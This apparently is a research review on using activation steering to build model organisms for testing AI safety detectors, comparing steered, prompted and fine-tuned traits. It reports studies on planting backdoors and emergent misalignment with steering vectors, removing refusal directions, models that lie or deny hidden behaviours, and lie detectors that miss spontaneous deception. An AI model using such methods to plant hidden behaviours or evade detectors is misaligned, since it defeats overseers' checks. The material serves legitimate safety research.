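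However, a steered state's distance from natural states doesn't by itself show whether the model is working normally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions, including patching along a mean difference, move activations off their natural distribution. They call a divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, like the vector (0.2, 0.2) in the yes-or-no example, which moved the activation without changing the probabilities. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use.

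Suppose a later layer of the flattery model contains a neuron that promotes words of praise. Its output is the flattery score minus 5, or zero if the score is below 5. Natural scores go no higher than 4.7, so this neuron plays no part in natural flattery. Steering at a strength of 2 raises the score to 7, which activates the neuron. The steered model then praises the user partly through a mechanism that the unsteered model never uses.

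In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways of this kind in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each unit's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any test prompt, so the pathways stayed silent until an intervention pushed a unit past its threshold. They then switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had depended on them. The interventions included mean differences at up to five times their normal size.

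Distance from natural activations did not reliably identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures identified them with an AUROC of 0.21–0.46. An AUROC below 0.5 means these successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others did. On a task about singular and plural verbs, neither measure exceeded 0.62.

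Liu and Chen got better results from a test on later layers. They limited each neuron there to the range it takes when the model gives the same answer without steering, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test identified cases where steering succeeded through the wrong mechanism with an AUROC of 0.82 or higher when individual neurons in the pathway left their usual range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

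Liu and Chen also ran the test on models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on the verb task for one method that searches for effective directions. The problem may therefore be rare in some models and common in others, but the test would miss abnormal combinations of normal values.

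### An edit that the model computes from

Another approach is to test what the model does with an edited activation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a task in which this question has a definite answer. The Stanford researchers trained a Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The visible part of a state has four possible values and depends only on which moves have occurred. The state also includes a hidden bit, which depends on the order of the moves as well. The researchers used two versions of the rules, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups they are based on.

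Shih and colleagues changed the activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, so that the activation encoded the opposite value. They left the written text unchanged. If the model treats the edited value as the current state, it should apply the next move to that value, whereas if the edit merely pushes the model toward some answer, that answer should not depend on the next move.

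The model's next state followed the edited value in 80% of cases under Q8 and 91% under D8, compared with about 2% for similar edits in unrelated directions. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer usually changed as the rules required. When they pasted in an activation from another run, where the next bit differed from the one the current move required, the model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases. The main result held in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%.

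The edit was itself a difference of means, restricted to 16 directions and added at one token. So a steering vector can change a state that a model uses in later computation, at least if training taught the model to track that state in writing. In a version trained only on final answers, a probe decoded the hidden bit perfectly at the same token, but editing the bit left the model's next answer at chance.

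Shih and colleagues then tried a standard steering method on the Q8 task, using a function vector, which is the average output of the few attention heads that contribute most to a task. The function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But it was 2.19 times as long as the direct edit, and the cosine between the two was only 0.25. The researchers conclude that the function vector does not simply write into the register, their name for the directions that hold the hidden bit. It may still do so in part, because it moves the activation a little over half as far in the edit's direction as the edit itself does (2.19 × 0.25).

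### Steering at natural size

Most tasks have no register with a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues used a different test for two tasks involving single words. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs to the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. For translation, the correct prompts paired "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". The shuffled prompts attached the same answers to the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Shih and colleagues tried to restore the right answer on shuffled prompts by changing the activation at the last token.

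If the steering vector recreates the state that the model reaches on a correct prompt, then copying the activation from that prompt into the same place should work. The steering vector should also work when rescaled to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations. The table shows the average gain for the right answer over 64 prompts, scaled so that 1 is the gain from copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt at the tested layer and every later layer.

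| Change at the tested layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the steering vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's vector at the same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction at the same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

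Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen (210.80 against 2.74) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22 against 0.78).

The tested layers come early in the network, while the attention heads behind the vectors sit at layers 16–18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama. So the last token may hold little information about the task at the tested layer, which would make the natural change small and the ratio large. The failed transplant is consistent with this, since the correct state could be stored at other tokens or form later. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and layer per model because steering was effective there, so the ratios are not typical values for steering.

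In particular, they don't carry over to persona vectors. A difference of means can't be longer than the average length of the differences that go into it. In the flattery example, the three differences have an average length of 3.15 and the vector has a length of 3, so at a strength of 1 the experimenter adds a change of natural size. That can be enough to change a model's answers. The evil vectors that Mishra and colleagues used did so in their Llama and Gemma models at a strength of 1, and at 2 the text was garbage. Anyone who plants a trait can run the natural-size test by checking whether the trait still appears at a strength of 1 or below.

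### Can we read the vector as the trait?

The word tasks show that a vector can produce the right behaviour without being the state its name suggests. In Qwen, a vector for a different task improved the past-tense answers at least as much as the past-tense vector did, so the name "past tense" would be misleading. Llama's vector was specific to its task, but the activation the model reaches by itself at the same place had no effect. If planted kindness works like this, a detector could find the kindness vector but not the states behind kindness in an unsteered model.

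The model also doesn't seem to turn the vector into a state of its own. Shih and colleagues added each of 14 effective vectors at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared in every case unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama, so the behaviour depended on the vector remaining in the residual stream until then. This complicates the earlier suggestion of subtracting αv before running a detector, because the model's remaining response to the vector was not enough to sustain the behaviour until late in the network.

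In another control, the prompt changed which of two labels stood for the correct answer. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering didn't follow it, so the vector wasn't a general signal for "the correct answer" either.

The register experiment suggests a stricter standard for planted values. The experimenter would keep the vector fixed, change the situation, and check whether the model's choice changes as the value requires.

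### Steering as a change in belief

There is also evidence that steering and prompting have much in common. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both as ways of changing how strongly a model believes that a concept, such as a psychopathic persona, applies. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior belief and examples in the prompt add evidence. The two effects add up in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it doesn't:

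log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers estimate the other four numbers from the model's answers. Of these, b is the starting belief, a is the effect of steering, γ is the effect of examples, and k is usually below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, a is 2, γ is 1 and k is 0.5. Without steering, the persona reaches even odds after 16 examples, because the square root of 16 cancels the −4. A steering strength of 1 raises the starting point to −2, so the persona reaches even odds after four examples.

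Bigelow and colleagues tested this on five sets of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona would answer "no" to half of the questions, so a general push toward "yes" can't explain the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Correlations were about as high for Qwen and Gemma models and for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The formula also predicted how many examples Llama-3.1-8B would need before it adopted the persona (a correlation of 0.97).

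This is good evidence that moderate steering changes these answers in the same way as extra examples do, but not that the two produce the same activations. The effects would also add up in the log-odds if the vector and the examples raised the same output score through separate mechanisms. Mishra and colleagues object that there may be no set of examples that reproduces the steered activations. They may well be right, but the formula could still predict the answers just as accurately. In fact, when Bigelow and colleagues recomputed their steering vectors from prompts that already contained an example, the cosine similarity with the original vectors dropped suddenly.

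The account also holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. Beyond about 1.5 for some personas and 3 for others, the probabilities in the Llama model drifted back toward 50%, even after many examples. Within that range, a steered model is probably much like a prompted one for a method that reads only such answers, but not necessarily for one that reads activations.

### Following the curve of natural activations

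Some unnatural states arise because steering moves activations in a straight line, while natural activations lie on a curve. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day on the circle.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the model's own activations. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted the curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along each path. Along the curve,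 the model's answer moved through the days in order, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any of the expected answers near the middle of the line.

Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the output probabilities differed from those the model produces naturally, added up over the whole path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. For people's ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. Across four tasks, which also included months and letters, steering along the curve kept outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones on average. When they instead searched for activations that would produce natural outputs, the path they found was closer to the curve than the straight line was.

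*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with numbers. It starts from activations for which a model predicts numbers around 300 and steers them in a straight line toward activations for which it predicts numbers around 700. When the average prediction reaches 500, the predictions are far more spread out than when the model reaches that average without steering.

For testbeds, this makes intermediate strengths the main concern. Adding the full difference of means moves the average plain answer to the average flattering one, but planting a fainter trait means stopping partway. If flattery lies on a curve, the faint versions used to find a detector's limit could be less natural than the strong ones. Xu and colleagues allow for a straight line that leaves the natural region and meets it again at particular strengths. Even the endpoint may be unnatural, because the average of several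 points on a curve usually lies off the curve.

Nobody knows yet whether curved steering would help with character traits. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy as untested, and their method relied on knowing the order of the days in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes that requirement by learning the curved set from activations without labels. Researchers could try this for flattery, since they can easily collect mildly and strongly flattering answers and check the result against them. For a value such as honesty, they would need natural activations from models known to hold it to different degrees, but steering was supposed to provide test cases without the need for such models.

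## How do steered traits differ from traits learned in training?

In some experiments, steered and trained traits hardly differ, because the fine-tuned model had in effect learned to add a constant vector to its own activations. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports this for Gemma 3 12B, on three tasks where the training examples never state what the model is supposed to learn. In the first, the model was trained to choose the riskier of two options, with neither labelled as risky, and then tested on whether it would describe itself as risk-seeking. In the second, it saw inputs and outputs of a function under a codename, such as f(x) = 3x + 2, and later had to describe the function. In the third, mentioned earlier, it learned how far "City 12345" is from other places and had to work out which city it is.

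The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices and trains small extra matrices alongside them. They put one adapter in a single layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter pushed the activations along nearly the same line whatever the text was about.

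They then removed the adapter and added a fixed vector instead. On the function task, using the average of what the adapter had added as the vector restored part of the generalization, but less reliably than the adapter. A vector they trained from scratch on the same examples matched or outperformed the fine-tuned models on all three tasks.

These results come from a restricted kind of fine-tuning. When the researchers put adapters in every layer, Gemma almost completely failed the tests for functions and cities, probably because it overfitted the training examples. The comparison of the 40 vectors covers only single-layer adapters, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole network, is equivalent to adding one vector. The researchers also chose to add the trained vectors only at the last token before the answer in the risk task, and only at the codename in the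 other two. A vector that makes the model treat "City 12345" as London therefore didn't need to encode when London was relevant.

### Three kinds of vector

This work involves three kinds of steering vector that are easy to confuse. Experimenters extract the first kind from contrasting text, as with persona vectors and most of the planted traits discussed so far. They optimize the second kind by gradient, starting from an arbitrary vector and adjusting it, as in ordinary training, until the model gives the desired answers. They compute the third kind from a fine-tuned model by averaging the difference that fine-tuning made to its activations.

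The obvious "London" vector discussed earlier was extracted, and the trained vectors that differed from it were optimized. The distinction matters because almost all the evidence that steering resembles fine-tuning comes from optimized and read-off vectors, while the usual proposal for planting a trait uses an extracted vector, the only kind that involves no training.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested read-off and optimized vectors on two further tasks, writing insecure code and playing a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. They fine-tuned models of 9 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each model described its trained behaviour correctly.

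| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Vector read off the fine-tuned model | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector optimized by gradient | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A rank-1 adapter adds b(a·x), where a and b are learned vectors and x is the input to the adapted matrix. The addition always points along b, and only its size varies with the input, so it is unsurprising that a single direction captures most of what the adapter does. Making the size constant as well loses little of the effect, which is a more informative result.

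The measure is generous. Some questions ask for a single word, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code, and a vector that simply promotes the word "insecure" would pass, which is the causal bypassing problem again. The table is good evidence that the vectors and the adapters have similar effects, but weaker evidence that either gives the model knowledge of itself. The directions for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19, and applying one task's vector to the other task produced correct descriptions only 10–22% of the time.

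Steered models can also resemble trained ones in their skills. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to optimize one constant vector per layer, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and compared the result with reinforcement learning on the whole model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, full training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 1% to 76% correct, and the vectors raised it to 70%. Across 16 combinations of model, training data and test, scores with the vectors ranged from 6.9 points below full training to 7.9 points above it. Low-rank adapters never scored more than 3.1 points below full training. Part of the gain over the original models probably came from learning the answer format, since an answer earned a reward only if the model put it in a marked box.

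Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning skills the model already has. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a vector can amplify existing features but can't create new ones. This assumption is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat larger gaps on six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. Models steered with one optimized vector per layer scored 1.7 to 4.7 points lower on average than with full fine-tuning, depending on the model.

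### Misalignment from a borrowed vector

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can transfer this effect to a model without such training.

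To obtain steering vectors, one study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference between their activations over the tokens of each request. This gave one vector per layer. The study then added the vectors to the original model at a few middle layers while it processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the original model never gave a coherent harmful answer, while the fine-tuned model did so 19.8% of the time and the steered model 23.3%.

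The pattern was the same in all six models tested, and vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports also worked. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so adding the difference between any two models' activations isn't enough to produce the result. The steered models also brought up code less often when nobody had asked for it. Subtracting the original model's activations and averaging over many requests seems to have kept more of the general misalignment than of the habit of writing code.

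Steering with a vector read off a fine-tuned model doesn't seem to copy that model's behaviour faithfully. In Cao and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT, the rate of harmful answers was 2.2% for the original model, 0.6% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 20.5% when steering with the vector from the fine-tuned model. The gap was smaller in Gemma3-12B, with 1.9% after fine-tuning and 11.2% after steering. Cao and colleagues present steering as reproducing, and even exceeding, the effect of fine-tuning, but the vector can't simply be transferring the fine-tuned model's behaviour if it produces harmful answers which that model rarely gives.

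Steering strength probably explains part of this. The main experiments used a strength of 3, which is three times the average change that fine-tuning made. In a separate sweep on Qwen3.5-27B, a strength of 1 gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time, even though the fine-tuned model gave them far more often. The rate reached 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of the 313 answers were still coherent. Adding vectors at neighbouring layers compounds the push as well, because each later layer receives the sum. If the vectors at four neighbouring layers are similar, a strength of 3 moves the activations by about twelve times the natural change. So the misalignment required a much larger disturbance than fine-tuning itself causes at those layers, which is a reason to doubt that it works in the same way. (The previous section discussed other tests of whether steered states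 are natural.)

The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, the second benchmark that Cao and colleagues used, consist of direct requests for harmful help. The term "emergent misalignment" originally described models trained on insecure code, which gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions but could still refuse such requests. A vector that mainly weakens refusal would score highly on both benchmarks without giving the model any broader ill will.

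### What weights can express and a vector cannot

A constant vector acts in the same way on every input, whereas a change in the weights can depend on the input. Adila and colleagues make the comparison exact for a single layer that turns its input x into x + WF(x). Here F(x) stands for the features that the layer computes from x, W for the weights that write those features back to the residual stream, and the first x for the part of the input that bypasses the layer. They compare a change ΔW in the weights with a steering adapter A applied to the layer's output:

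x + (W + ΔW)F(x) = x + WF(x) + ΔW·F(x)

(I + A)(x + WF(x)) = x + WF(x) + A(x + WF(x))

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In the first line, the last term depends only on the features, so changing W can make the output respond differently to any feature but can't alter the x that bypasses the layer. In the second line, the adapter acts on the sum of x and WF(x), so it can't adjust one without the other. Each method can therefore express functions that the other can't, so using both can express more than either alone.

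This "steering" is more flexible than the kind used to plant traits, because A is a matrix and its effect varies with the input. With a constant steering vector, the last term is just αv.

A one-number version of the example shows what this means for a trait. Let x be positive when the prompt contains a trigger and negative when it doesn't. Let F(x) equal x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and let W be 1. Suppose we want to raise the output from 4 to 8 when the trigger is present.

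| Change | Output | With trigger (x = 2) | Without trigger (x = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + F(x) | 4 | −2 |
| Weights | x + 3F(x) | 8 | −2 |
| Linear steering adapter | 2(x + F(x)) | 8 | −4 |
| Constant vector | x + F(x) + 4 | 8 | 2 |

All three changes have the desired effect when the trigger is present, but only the change in weights has no effect when the trigger is absent. Testing the three models only on triggered prompts would show no difference between them.

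The derivation also explains how an adapter without a bias can behave like a constant vector. The term ΔW·F(x) is nearly constant if it relies on features that are active at about the same level on almost every input. The single-layer adapters in Gemma may rely on such features. The comparison treats F as fixed, but real fine-tuning also changes the weights that compute the features, and usually the attention heads too, so it can change the model in more ways than the first line of the derivation shows.

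### A backdoor from a constant vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports a result that is surprising given this difference. The researchers trained Gemma to choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a trigger. They then optimized a single vector on the same examples and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new examples of the same type, the steered model made the right choice almost every time.

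Later layers probably make the steered behavior depend on the trigger. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and takes information from the tokens whose keys match. For example, if the last token's query is (1, 0) and the trigger's key is (0, 2), their dot product is 0, and the head gives the trigger no extra weight. If steering shifts the query to (1, 1), the dot product rises to 2 and the head starts to take information from the trigger. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches the new part of the query, so the same shift has very little effect. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the original queries at the last token in all layers, which supports this explanation.

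So a constant vector can plant a conditional trait, at least when the unchanged weights already represent the trigger in a usable way. Unlike a vector, training could presumably build a detector for a trigger that the model doesn't yet distinguish. The vector here was also optimized on examples with and without the trigger. There is no reason to expect that a vector extracted from, for instance, flattering and plain answers would point in a direction that exploits a trigger.

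The backdoor result does not extend to broad generalization. The main test of generalization was whether the model could report that it had a backdoor. The steered and fine-tuned models both failed, scoring lower than the original Gemma. Since fine-tuning failed too, we can't tell from this test whether a vector can produce everything that a successfully trained backdoor would.

### Trained traits that leave ordinary activations alone

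A read-off vector depends on the text the experimenter uses to compare the two models. If a trained trait changes activations only in certain situations, a comparison on ordinary text will miss it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) reports this in two of three models.

All three were versions of Qwen3-14B that had generalized from narrow training to something broader:

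- One learned to answer questions about numbers with former German place names, such as Danzig, and began to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history.
- Another learned to add poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and went on to give dangerous advice on other matters when a prompt mentioned the sea.
- The third learned to give false answers to trivia questions and, under certain system prompts, gave false answers to other questions as well.

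For each model, Kutsyk and Zieliński ran the original and the fine-tuned version on ordinary requests and averaged the difference in activations. They added this average, the "neutral trace", to the fine-tuned model's activations while asking it in 12 ways whether it had any unusual behaviour. If the trace carries the trait, adding more of it should make the model more likely to mention the trait.

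Adding the trace made only the German model name its behaviour more often, on 3 more of the 12 prompts. The model with the poisoned recipes named its behaviour on 7 fewer prompts, and the lying model on 1 fewer. Kutsyk and Zieliński also passed each trace directly to the model's output layer to see which words it promotes. For the German model, 12 of the top 100 words were related to Germany. For the other two, none were related to the trait, and the trace mostly promoted the openings of normal helpful answers, such as "Here" and "Certainly", which may be why adding it suppressed the reports. The check can detect the poison when it is present, since it found 10 related words in activations from recipe requests.

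The experiment used only twelve prompts, and it tests what a trace contains, not whether the trace could plant the trait in the original model. But the word check matches the reports. In the German model, training shifted activations even on unrelated requests, much as a constant vector would. In the other two models, the trait left little sign until the relevant situation arose. A vector that an experimenter adds at every token is present in every conversation. A detector that reads ordinary conversations could therefore find a steered trait easily and still miss trained traits that show only in certain situations.

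Kutsyk and Zieliński also compared two ways of using the same direction. They had trained Qwen to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a certain marker, and computed a direction for this behaviour by contrasting the model's activations on its training prompts with those on ordinary prompts. This is extraction from contrasting text, but inside a model that already has the trained trait. They then tried to get the model to admit the habit in English, which it did on 8% of prompts with the best steering setting and on 89% with an adapter trained to move the activations towards the same direction.

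With strong steering at a late layer, the model answered in French 99.8% of the time. The vector made the model perform the behaviour, whereas the adapter made it describe the behaviour. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between vectors and weights, because the adapter was also trained to answer such questions in fluent English and the vector was not. But it does show that the right direction alone does not determine what a model does with it.

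### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same traits

Direct comparisons of steering and training on the same traits are rare. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, set out to compare prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, but reported no fine-tuning results. They extracted vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from contrasting prompts, added them at layer 15, and had a judge model score how strongly the answers showed each behaviour.

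Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) and on misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It scored much lower on imitating character types such as pirates and vegans (67.1 against 88.7) and famous people such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Averaged over all behaviours, steering also lowered the relevance of the answers from about 80 to 44 and their coherence from about 88 to 49. A careful experimenter might get better averages, since Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20 and quality collapsed at the high end.

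Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can change a model's manner but can't supply the knowledge that an identity requires. This is hard to reconcile with the codename experiments, where a vector added at the words "City 12345" enabled Gemma to answer factual questions about the real city. Gemma already knew those facts, but Llama presumably knows a good deal about Marie Curie too, so the difference may lie in how the researchers made and applied the vectors. The successful ones were mostly optimized by gradient and acted only at the codename, while Bas and Novak extracted theirs from ten prompts per behaviour and used one layer for all 50 behaviours. Their result is therefore better evidence about the standard method than about what vectors can do in general.

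In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) compared methods, including fine-tuning, for giving a model an emotion such as anger or joy. They measured whether the model's free text expressed the emotion and whether it chose that emotion when asked how it felt. The table shows representative settings for Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors come from labelled emotional text, and the last column is a judge's rating from 1 to 5.

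| Method | Free text shows the emotion | Self-report names it | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with instructions only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 3.8 |
| Vector at all layers, high strength | 92.4% | 33.8% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.3 |
| Preference training | 57.8% | 34.0% | 3.8 |

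Prompting with examples worked best overall, but the comparison between steering and supervised fine-tuning is more relevant here. The model steered with the vector at two middle layers and the fine-tuned model expressed the emotion about equally often in free text, but the steered model named it almost every time and the fine-tuned model less than half the time. A questionnaire validated on the steered model would therefore look nearly perfect but miss most of the fine-tuned cases.

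The training data may explain this gap better than the method does. The fine-tuned model was trained on everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, which teaches it how to write but not how to answer questions about feelings. For the personality trait of extraversion, by contrast, fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but poorly on situational questions and in their writing style. Their training data consisted of statements that a person with or without the trait would agree with, which closely resemble questionnaire items. In both cases, the trained trait showed up most clearly in the format the model was trained on.

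The methods also differ in how finely an experimenter can adjust a trait. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that stronger steering steadily increased the emotion in the text but lowered its quality. More steps of supervised fine-tuning also increased the emotion fairly smoothly, and the quality stayed high. Adding "slightly" or "intensely" to a prompt made much less difference.

Side effects depended on the method too. Steering Llama toward agreeableness made it agree with more stereotypes, while fine-tuning it to be neurotic made it easier to jailbreak. Joy weakened safety whether it was induced by steering or by prompting. A steered model and a fine-tuned one with the same intended trait may therefore differ in their unintended traits.

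### What later training does to a written-in trait

Developers often fine-tune a model again after giving it a trait, so a planted trait might need to survive further training. Glass and colleagues tested this on the five models described earlier, whose weights they had edited to remove a refusal direction or to amplify a direction for short answers. They trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used a general set of questions and answers in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. Reinforcement learning used a reward model that scored the edited model's own answers, giving harmful ones low scores.

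| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

One refusal per thousand answers in the training data was enough to bring back much of the original behaviour, though the amount varied by model. Llama-3-8B recovered to a refusal rate of 45% and Qwen3-14B to 86%, while SOLAR-10.7B refused slightly more often than before the edit. The supervised data contained little that rewarded long answers, and brevity survived better on average. Glass and colleagues conclude that a planted behaviour fades to the extent that later training works against it. They did not vary the share of refusals in the data, so this is a reasonable interpretation of a few conditions, not a measured relationship.

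Across all 20 training runs, later training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, even in the models that had gone back to refusing. Training changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random ones, but these changes were almost perpendicular to what the edit had removed (an average cosine of 0.071), so they did not put it back. The models must have recovered their refusals in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

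This undermines the idea of defining a planted trait as a direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the refusal direction was still missing from the weights, so the experimenter's record of the edit was still correct. That record implied that the models would not refuse, but they refused 61% of harmful requests on average. A detector that looked for the original direction would probably have matched the record and mispredicted the behaviour. Experimenters who train a planted model further therefore need to measure the trait again.

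It is less clear whether trained traits last longer. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which trained backdoors persisted through safety training. But later training has few chances to correct a hidden backdoor, whereas every harmful request in the data exposes missing refusals. Glass and colleagues had no models that learned brevity or compliance through training alone. Their edits also removed or amplified a direction that the model already used, whereas a constant vector would be stored in a bias, which later training could simply cancel. To compare durability fairly, an experimenter would have to train a trait into one model, write the same trait into another with a vector, match the two for strength, and put both through the same further training.

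## Which questions suit a steered testbed, and which a trained or prompted one?

A steered model suits questions about a known change in activations, such as how strong a planted vector must be for a detector to find it, or whether the detector confuses flattery with cheerfulness. Testing whether the detector finds traits that a model acquired in training requires trained models. Prompted models are the easiest to set up and are useful for first checks, but a detector can do much better on them than on models that misbehave without instructions.

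| | Steered model | Prompted model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the builder knows | The exact change at the steered layer | The exact instruction | The training data and method |
| Cost | A contrast set and some forward passes | A few sentences | A training run and often thousands of examples |
| Control of strength | Fine, until the text degrades | Coarse | Fine if the builder blends weights, otherwise by retraining |
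| Realism | Low, because the same push acts on every steered token | Low for hidden traits, high for traits that a deployer might request | Higher, but it depends heavily on the training method |
| Independence from the method tested | Low if the method uses a similar contrast set | Low if the method learned from prompted examples | Higher, but narrow training leaves marks that some methods pick up |

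*Three types of model organism* sorts model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible to stress-test a safety technique, natural ones show how a failure could arise in realistic training, and constructed ones simply contain the phenomenon that researchers want to study. Steered and prompted models fit best in the constructed group. Neither can show how a value would arise in training, because neither acquires the value through training.

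The main weakness of prompted models is that a lie detector can do well on deception they were told to produce and much worse on spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) splits a detector's results by whether an added instruction had told the model to deceive. The detector's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous deception. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses in the test set for the smaller model were spontaneous, so a combined score would have hidden the problem. A detector that scored 0.95 on the instructed cases and 0.61 on the spontaneous ones would average about 0.92 across that test set.

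Prompted models also show their trait where it doesn't belong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they showed it on up to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, compared with at most 1.0% for models trained directly to have the same quirks. It therefore makes sense to use both prompted and trained models and report their results separately. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on models prompted to lie about facts they know, and on 13 fine-tuned models that reason openly about a hidden behaviour but deny it when asked. Prompting is still the most realistic choice when the concern is the instruction itself, such as a hidden system prompt telling a shopping assistant to favour one brand.

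### Fine-tuning leaves marks too

Narrow fine-tuning can produce something very similar to an added steering vector, so fine-tuned organisms may also have the circularity problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 organisms with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then inserted these averages into a neutral prompt and recorded which words the model favoured. Depending on the model, 20–80% of the top 20 words were related to the training topic, although the web text had nothing to do with it.

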